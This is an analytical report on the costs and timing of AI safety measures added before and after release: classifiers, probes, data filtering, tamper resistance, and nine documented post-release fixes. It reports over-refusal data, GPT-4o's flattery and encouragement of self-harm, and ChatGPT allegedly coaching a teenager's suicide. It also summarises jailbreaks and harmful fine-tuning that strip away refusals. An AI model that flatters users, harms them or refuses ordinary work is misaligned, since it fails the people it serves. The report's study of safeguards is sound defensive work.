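| Probe | Training examples, access to activations | Days to weeks | Change a setting |
| Added instructions | A page of text and some tests | Hours | Delete the text |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, a training run, new tests | Days to weeks | Restore the old weights |
| Routing | A classifier and a second model | Hours, if both exist | Change a setting |

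Adjusting an existing layer can take very little data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three small models that refused 88% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 44% in languages with little text online, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in those languages, but the harm scores were lower. Without retraining the main model, the researchers recalibrated a small classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language and used it to steer the model towards or away from refusing. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests reached 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two earlier methods.

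A safety layer that is easy to switch on can also easily be left off. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers had been off for 11 months on traffic from its contractors. Anthropic had already paid to develop them, so cost probably doesn't explain why they were off.

### Computing

Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's first classifiers increased the computing needed for each request by 23.7%, about the same as the energy penalty on a retrofitted coal plant, and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In automated tests, the system blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 14% for the model alone.

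An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for prizes of up to $15,000. But the 0.38% figure doesn't apply to that prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the later version did.

Anthropic's testers then found attacks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless when classified separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and reply together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier used 50% more computing than the old pair.

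To reduce the computation needed, they put a smaller classifier in front, which checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger, better one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's to decide what to block.

| System | Computing (old pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
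|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

If the old pair added 23.7% to the computing bill, the newest system should add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller main model, because the same classifier would make up more of the bill.

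The new system refuses about a third fewer requests than the older type in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured refusal rates of 0.073% for the older type and 0.050% for the new one. Anthropic describes a fall of 87%, but that starts from a rate of 0.38%. Adding the probe raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The 0.050% comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, and it presumably includes some requests that deserved to be blocked.

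The saving in computing is much more convincing, and other work on probes supports it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), which reports earlier experiments at Anthropic, found that probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, also found that probes need little computing, but probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. A developer who relies on a probe therefore has to keep checking that it works on current traffic.

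Added instructions can cost more than expected because the model processes them with every request. A 2,000-character addition is about 500 tokens. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens, so the addition would cost half a cent per request, or $5,000 per million requests, before any discount for repeated text.

### Delay

If a filter checks a reply only after it is complete, the user may be left looking at an empty screen. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by checking the reply token by token, so the user sees the text as the model generates it. But the user may already have read the start of a harmful answer when the system stops it.

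A probe can avoid even this. Li and Zhan built one for models that handle images as well as text. Before a reply appears, the probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the reply will be harmful, without a second pass through the model.

Some checks can run after the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude to assess each conversation just after it has answered. The servers still hold their calculations from the conversation, so they only have to process a short instruction and generate a few tokens. The assessment comes too late to block that answer, but it can help the company find people who are misusing the model.

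### Over-refusal

Anthropic deliberately accepted a lot of over-refusal when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, because Fable 5 could have helped someone make a biological weapon. Improving the filter before launch would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

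The filter was very broad. A reporter who asked "What is protein?" got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In August Anthropic released a retrained classifier as a retrofit to a model already in use. The work took "several weeks", and in Anthropic's tests the new classifier cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug development still went to the weaker model.

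The broad filter seems to have cost Anthropic some business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one person's account, without a dollar figure, but it shows how a refusal can lose a company more revenue than the price of one request.

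Telling users about a safeguard can also increase over-refusal. Fable 5 originally gave worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI and didn't tell users it was doing so. After complaints, Anthropic made the switch to a weaker model visible. It warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

An average refusal rate can hide problems like these because refusals aren't spread evenly across users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A filter with an average refusal rate of 0.05% could go unnoticed by most customers and still make the product nearly useless to a virologist.

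More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on a test of borderline questions and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates reflect the models' own training rather than added filters, but they suggest that a developer can often reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe.

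Li and Zhan argue that much over-refusal comes from judging only the request. A model may respond to an alarming question with a warning or a polite refusal, so a filter that blocks the question can prevent a harmless answer. Their probe is designed to flag only requests that would lead to a harmful reply. It refused far fewer harmless requests than existing filters while detecting harm about as well.

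### Defences that cost more than they are worth

Anthropic's results come from years of work on its own models. Cheaper methods that anyone can add have a much more mixed record.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared 11 of these defences on six small open-weight models. It measured how many unsafe requests each model still answered, how many harmless ones it refused, how well it did on standard tests, and how much extra text it had to process.

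The defence that blocked the most unsafe requests has the model consider whether a request is harmful before answering. It cut the share of unsafe requests that the model Mistral answered from 28% to 1%. But Mistral also refused 68% of ordinary harmless requests, up from 2%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 55% to about 1%. The same defence worked quite well on Llama, where unsafe answers fell from 7.5% to 1.5%, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, and the maths score didn't change.

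Another defence runs several altered copies of each request and compares the results. On Llama, it increased delay and energy use by more than 400% but reduced unsafe answers only from 7.5% to 7.0%. The test is a little unfair because it used plain unsafe questions, while the method is meant for elaborate jailbreaks. Still, few companies would accept every request taking five times as long.

The study recommends a simple rule-based filter that rejects improbably worded text, describing it as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. The filter added little overhead and left test scores almost unchanged. But it would be a bad default for a chatbot because, by the study's own figures, it made all six models refuse 43–45% of ordinary harmless requests and reduced unsafe answers by at most 3.5 percentage points. Having a separate model check the replies caused far fewer refusals,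 but it also did little for safety, and the share of unsafe answers rose on two of the six models.

In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) at Intel tested a different kind of add-on, a "harness" of about 200 lines of code that wraps around a model without changing it. They designed it for companies that can't retrain the models they use. The harness checks for suspicious wording, adds safety instructions suited to what it finds, marks text from outside sources as untrusted, and replaces some risky answers with a refusal. Another model generates improvements to the harness, which keeps only those that pass a test.

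In the second round of the study, the harness cut unsafe behaviour by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 3.1% to zero, but the share of harmless agent tasks that the model refused rose from 42.3% to 61.5%. Marking outside text as untrusted, without the rest of the harness, also cut unsafe behaviour to zero and caused fewer refusals overall. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the full harness raised the unsafe rate from 4.5% to 5.4%, while the marking alone lowered it to 2.7%.

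These percentages appear to come from only 13 harmless agent tasks, each run twice, so refusals rose from 11 to 16 out of 26. None of the differences in that round was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues later found that their automated judge had mislabelled some answers. After they corrected the judge and used a new set of 290 items, Haiku refused 28% of harmless requests with or without the harness, and GPT-5.3-Codex refused fewer with it.

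In a final round of tests on six models, the harness significantly improved safety only on the two that had behaved worst without it. The keyword rules were also easy to evade. They flagged 38.7% of plain-text attacks but only 0.4% after simple spelling changes. An earlier version of the harness had slowed Haiku's average response from 4.8 to 6.1 seconds, which is a long delay for such an uncertain benefit.

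In both studies, the effects varied so much from model to model that a company has to test a safety layer on its own model before it can know the drawbacks.

### Staff time

People have to write the rules, label difficult cases, investigate suspicious accounts and answer complaints. To improve Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and tested the retrained classifier. The company hasn't published what this cost.

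Users can report a mistake by clicking a thumbs-down button, and API customers can file an appeal. These reports help staff find errors, but someone has to sort through them.

Monitoring creates even more work, because a small error rate across a huge number of conversations produces many false alarms. With a 1% false-positive rate, Anthropic's self-assessment system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, the 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working full-time every day.

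Anthropic reduces the work of human review by having Claude give each conversation a priority score. The system catches 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier finds, so reviewers can start with those and leave most of the rest, but they will miss some real misuse.

### A worked example

Suppose a service spends $100 million a year on computing and handles 10 billion requests. It earns $200 million from about 830,000 customers, who pay $240 a year each. The main running costs of a filter are then:

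Yearly cost = (computing bill × overhead) + (requests × wrong-refusal rate × revenue lost per wrong refusal)

In this example, the old filter increases computing by 25% and wrongly refuses 0.38% of requests, while the new one increases computing by 1% and wrongly refuses 0.05%. These numbers are close to Anthropic's published figures.

The revenue lost per refusal is the hardest number to estimate. If the service loses only what it would have earned from that request, the loss is 2 cents. If one wrong refusal in 1,000 makes a customer leave for a year, the average loss is 24 cents.

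| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $25 million | $1 million |
| Wrongly refused requests | 38 million | 5 million |
| Lost revenue at 2 cents per refusal | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Lost revenue at 24 cents per refusal | $9.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | $26–34 million | $1.1–2.2 million |

Computing accounts for most of the old filter's cost in both cases. With the new filter, lost revenue exceeds the cost of computing once each wrong refusal costs more than 20 cents. A broad filter like the one Fable 5 had at launch could be much more expensive. If it wrongly blocked 1% of requests, at 24 cents per refusal, the service would lose $24 million in revenue, compared with $1 million for computing if that cost stayed the same.

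Staff could easily cost more than either computing or refusals. Ten specialists at $400,000 each would add $4 million a year, and the new filter would then cost about $6 million in total, or 3% of revenue. For a service a tenth of the size, computing and refusals would cost a tenth as much, but it might still need ten specialists, which would bring the total to about 21% of revenue. A small company would probably do better to buy a ready-made classifier or rely on the layers its model's developer already runs.

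## Which AI safety measures have to be built in before release?

Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of an AI model have to do it before or during training, because nobody has found a reliable way to remove the knowledge afterwards. They can add most other safety measures after release if the model is hosted, though some work better when they start early. With an open-weight model, any measure that has to protect every copy must be in the weights at release.

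### Leaving dangerous material out

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, so a developer can keep it ignorant of a subject by removing the relevant text beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. A keyword search of every document cleared about 92% of them, and the strictest filter removed the rest. A more selective version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged in the data for the final phase of training.

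The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the removed subject and no lower on unrelated ones. On one test, which presented each possible answer separately, they scored no better than chance. The questions covered fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results don't directly show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as the training. The whole filtering run took a larger share of machine time, occupying 80 chips for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one of the models would take perhaps 16,000 chip-hours at typical efficiency. But a developer can reuse the filtered text, and filtering adds proportionally less for larger models, which need more computation to train on the same text.

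A developer who decides after training to filter the training data has to train the model again from the start. That takes about 120 times as much computation as running the classifier beforehand. Retrofitting carbon capture equipment costs only about 10% more than installing it when the plant is built.

Anyone who has the weights can train a filtered model on the missing subject, so O'Brien and colleagues measured how long the filter's effect lasted. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on unrelated text, which a company might do for its own purposes, didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards added after pretraining.

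The financial barrier is still low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text would be harder. The research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests.

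Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Models trained without viral proteins did worse on those proteins and about as well on others. The effect grew with model size, but about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Developers usually release such models as open weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard.

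A more precise filter has a stronger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned very little medicine. An unfiltered model could match its medical knowledge with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The filtered model lost a little knowledge of biology but could still learn to refuse medical questions.

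Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which adds about 2% to the number of steps. They then measured how much medical text a model with about 1 billion parameters needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to catch up | Relative to document filtering |
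|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. That is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

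Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions on the missing subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model that can search the web may still need other safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and that a developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run. It is also unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

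### Teaching safety during pretraining

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. A model trained only on safe text may still comply with a harmful request, perhaps because it has never learned to recognise one. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore kept much of the harmful material but rewrote it. They used a language model to add context to risky web pages and explain the dangers. The model turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into lessons about why such requests are harmful. The researchers also inserted a warning tag into harmful text, so that when the finished model writes, software can drop any wording that seems likely to lead to the tag.

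The tests of these measures used models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model also received ordinary safety fine-tuning, then some training on school maths problems to see whether its safety would survive a harmless change.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
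| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The tags worked far less well when they were introduced in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. After the maths training, models first trained on the tags in fine-tuning answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for models trained on them in pretraining. This is unusually direct evidence that timing matters, because the measure was much the same in both cases.

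Rewriting text costs much more than filtering it. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to write about 100 billion tokens, and the pretraining budget was about 600 billion:

Computation for rewriting ÷ computation for training = (2 × 8 × 100) ÷ (6 × 1.7 × 600) ≈ 26%

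The share would be much smaller for a larger model, and the text is public, so other developers can reuse it. Cost probably affects adoption here too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that add little complexity and don't make the model less capable. Adding documents to an existing training mix mostly meets both conditions.

Starting partway through pretraining is sometimes safer than starting at the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but varied the starting point. With ordinary text generation, models fresh from pretraining were safest when the special material began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. When the tags steered the output, starting at the beginning worked better. Models that saw only safe text throughout were the least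 safe under ordinary generation.

These results come from small models, and the maths training tests only whether safety survives a change that isn't meant to weaken it. O'Brien and colleagues tried deliberately harmful training on some of Maini's models, and the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant than the ordinary one. They suspect that a model needs to see examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but doesn't need to see dangerous technical facts.

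### Changing a finished model

Applying safety fine-tuning or unlearning to a model already in use costs far less than a new pretraining run, but the changes tend to be shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place.

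Unlearning aims to remove the ability itself. In one common method, developers train the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on dangerous topics but unchanged on harmless ones. This can damage useful knowledge, because dangerous and legitimate science share vocabulary and reasoning (*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Unlearned knowledge also comes back easily. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing token filtering took 13 times as much further training as reversing unlearning. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In independent tests, even the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps.

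It may be possible to resume pretraining instead. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) continued pretraining existing models on text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence, and taught the models to refuse related requests. The models kept 93% of their original score on a general-knowledge test, though a commercial developer might find even that loss too large.

Tamper-resistant training is supposed to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER, which simulates harmful training and adjusts the model to stay safe after a similar change. The simulation takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER uses each result for many adjustments. In one test, a small model trained with PATCHER answered 18% of harmful requests after real harmful training, compared with 56% after ordinary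 safety training. With a different set of harmful training examples, the figures were 71% and 76%. Developers can't choose which examples an attacker will use, so a defence that varies this much is hard to rely on.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. Every model refused much less often after at least one kind of modification, while its general ability fell by no more than 10%.

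This fragility matters less for a hosted model, because most users can't change the weights and the developer can repeat a fix whenever it wears off. The developer can also reverse a mistake. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

### Once the weights are public

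OpenAI couldn't have done that with gpt-oss, because people already had their own copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as a one-way step, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't take back an open one. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework strongly supports open release, which makes its account of the limits of open release more convincing.

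Companies that host the model can still add their own safety layers, and classifiers remain useful at that stage, according to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). But a company may also accidentally weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary data.

The original developer's last good opportunity to retrofit a model comes just before its weights go public. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, with limited access at first, so the developer can watch how people use it and improve the safeguards while changes still reach everyone. Tse and colleagues add that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a hosted one, because they will have so little control after an open release.

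Few developers seem to test how deliberate harmful training affects their models before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of such a test.

### How cost-cutting can weaken refusals

Built-in safety can fail even if nobody changes the weights. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can make such a model faster by using even fewer experts per token, which is a one-line change in common software for running models.

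Running the models with about two thirds of their usual number of experts made them generate text 15–28% faster when the server handled eight requests at a time. But when the prompt told the models not to refuse, using fewer experts significantly increased harmful compliance on three of the nine. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points on OLMoE and by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Human reviewers put the Qwen1.5-MoE increase at 13.6 points rather than 18.4, which is still serious. General-knowledge scores on those three models fell by less than two points.

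The effect varied a lot between models. Cutting OLMoE's experts by half raised its harmful compliance by 36 points, while two other models became safer. All nine models were open-weight and most were small, so the results may not apply to the leading hosted models.

Most of the damage happened while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that. On the three affected models, this kept at least 85% of the speedup and brought the change in harmful compliance to between −2.1 and +1.3 points.

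A plant operator who shuts down a capture unit knows that emissions will rise, but an AI operator who reduces the number of active experts in a mixture-of-experts model might see almost no change in accuracy and not notice that the model refuses fewer harmful requests. Operators therefore need to retest refusals whenever they change how a model runs, even if its developer built the safety in.

### Twenty models in the life of one plant

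Coal plants often run for 40 years or more, while AI models are retired much sooner. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, after about 25 months. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026. These are only two models from one company, and businesses can often use an old model for longer through an API. But if two years is typical, a developer goes through about 20 generations of models in 40 years of a coal plant's operation.

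Fixing a safety problem in the next model is a serious alternative to retrofitting the current one, especially when the fix is expensive. An AI developer may have to wait only a few months for the next model, whereas the owner of a 20-year-old coal plant who waits for its replacement may go on emitting for another 20 years. The developer can also use measures in the next model that don't work as retrofits, such as data filtering, and was going to pay for most of the training anyway.

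Suppose a developer finds a weakness six months into a model's two-year life, and a safer successor is due six months later. A fix that takes one month to add would protect users for 17 months if they stay with the old model until it is retired, but only five if they all switch as soon as they can. A filter that uses 1% more computing could easily be worth adding for five months, although no one would build a capture unit for so short a period.

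Waiting for the next model leaves current users unprotected. That model may also be the same pretrained model with new fine-tuning, in which case it still has whatever dangerous knowledge the old one had.

An absorber tower usually stays with its plant, but some of the work on a safety retrofit carries over to the next AI model, so replacing models quickly needn't make retrofits wasteful. A developer can often move a separate classifier to the next model with some adjustment, and can reuse its rules and training examples. A probe needs retraining because it reads the activations of one particular model.

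Replacing a model helps least when its weights are open, because nobody can withdraw it from service. Qwen1.5-MoE was released in 2024, and Potraghloo and colleagues could still download and run it in 2026.

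## How often have developers added safety measures after release, and what made them do it?

Nobody knows how often AI developers add safety measures to models already in use, because no public register tracks deployed models and later changes to them. The table below lists nine documented cases at five companies from 2025 and 2026. In seven of them, the change came within six weeks of a lawsuit, a government order or a wave of complaints. Laws written for AI played little part, and several of those laws exempt older models.

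### Nine cases

| Service | Measure | Trigger | Time from trigger to change | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Return to an earlier, less flattering version | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring, April 2025 | 4 days | OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 |
| Meta's chatbots | No conversations with teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders or romance | Press reports, August 2025 | About 2 weeks | Meta went further in January 2026 |
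| ChatGPT | Sensitive messages go to a more careful model | Lawsuit over a teenager's death, August 2025 | About 1 month | Began as a test |
| ChatGPT | Parental controls | The same lawsuit | 5 weeks | Optional for families |
| ChatGPT (default model) | Training to respond better to people in distress | The same lawsuit, plus earlier plans | 5–6 weeks | Part of the default model |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits from late 2024 onwards | About 1 year | In force from 25 November 2025 |
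| Grok | Limits on editing images of real people | Public backlash and official inquiries, from late December 2025 | 2–3 weeks | Reporters still got round it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Classifier against one jailbreak | US government order, June 2026 | 19 days | In place when the model returned |
| Claude.ai | New default instructions on voting advice | 2026 midterm elections | Unclear | Applies to Claude.ai |

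The response times start at the event that put pressure on the company, which can come long after the first harm. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, died in April 2025, more than five months before ChatGPT had parental controls.

### What set them off

The quickest fix was the only one prompted mainly by a company's own monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had passed the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

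By Sunday the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few safety measures can be deployed that fast. OpenAI could do it because it already had the old version and knew how it behaved.

Lawsuits prompted several of the slower changes. Raine's parents sued in late August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his suicide. A week later OpenAI promised to let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts about acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The controls launched on 29 September. They also let parents set hours when a child can't use the service, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death*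 (2025).

The lawsuit may have affected the timetable for these changes more than the plans. Graziosi (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had been working on the controls since earlier that year. OpenAI released the update for people in distress on 3 October, but its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) notes that the company had described this work when it launched GPT-5, before the family sued.

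More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI with its October update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. By OpenAI's own measure, then, 20–35% of those responses remained.

Meta added safety measures after Reuters reported in mid-August 2025 that its internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was blocking the chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance. The chatbots would direct teenagers to expert resources instead, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while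 it built a new version.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personalities, took much longer. Families began suing it in late 2024. It added parental controls in the following months but did not announce an end to open-ended chats for under-18s until 29 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company gave itself until 25 November to identify those users. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the limit has been in force since that date.

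Elon Musk's company xAI restricted Grok's image tools in two steps after people began using them in late December 2025 to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The company first responded to press questions with "legacy media lies", according to PBS. In the second week of January it restricted image generation and editing. On 14 January it announced that no user, paying or not, could edit real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then California had opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

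*Grok Will No Longer Generate Bikini Images of Real People*, an article on the consumer technology site Smartprix, described inconsistent enforcement of the restriction at the start. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, even after saying that the people in the photographs hadn't consented.

The Fable 5 case is the only one in which a government effectively forced a company to change a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for selected partners that had fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for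 everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic had objected to the order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Agencies in the same government department had tested and approved Fable 5 in the days before its release, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). That approval evidently gave the company little protection against the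 later order.

### Why some changes took days and others a year

Technical difficulty explains part of the variation in timing. Restoring an old version takes about a day, while training a classifier takes weeks. But difficulty can't explain Character.AI's timing, because its measure was mostly an age limit.

A better explanation in those cases is how much the measure cost the company. OpenAI lost little by withdrawing an update that users had begun to complain about. Character.AI had to turn away a group of customers from its main product, and did so only after a year of lawsuits. One of xAI's early limits, by contrast, reserved image creation and editing for paying subscribers. The company said this would make it easier to hold abusers to account, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe.

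The type of pressure probably matters too. The government order took Fable 5 offline immediately, so every day without a fix cost Anthropic revenue. A lawsuit costs a company little until it nears a trial or settlement, although the publicity can hurt it right away. With only nine cases, it's hard to separate the effects of pressure and cost.

### Customers can reverse a change

User protests can lead a developer to reverse even the removal of a whole model. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear. Subscribers told OpenAI that they needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's conversational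 style (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI took a less drastic step in September 2025, when ChatGPT began sending individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a model designed to handle them more carefully. After users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Each switch applied only to that message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

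OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then 0.1% of users chose it each day, which could have been several hundred thousand people on a service with more than 700 million users. The company gave low use as the reason, so the retirement doesn't belong in the table of safety measures, even though it ended access to a model with a known weakness.

### Silent changes, and harms that changed nothing

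Companies announce new safeguards more readily than they announce removing them. In the clearest known lapse, Anthropic's filters were off for 11 months on contractors' traffic. GPT-4o's April update was a subtler case, since it had much the same effect as removing a safeguard, though nobody decided to remove one. OpenAI concluded that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

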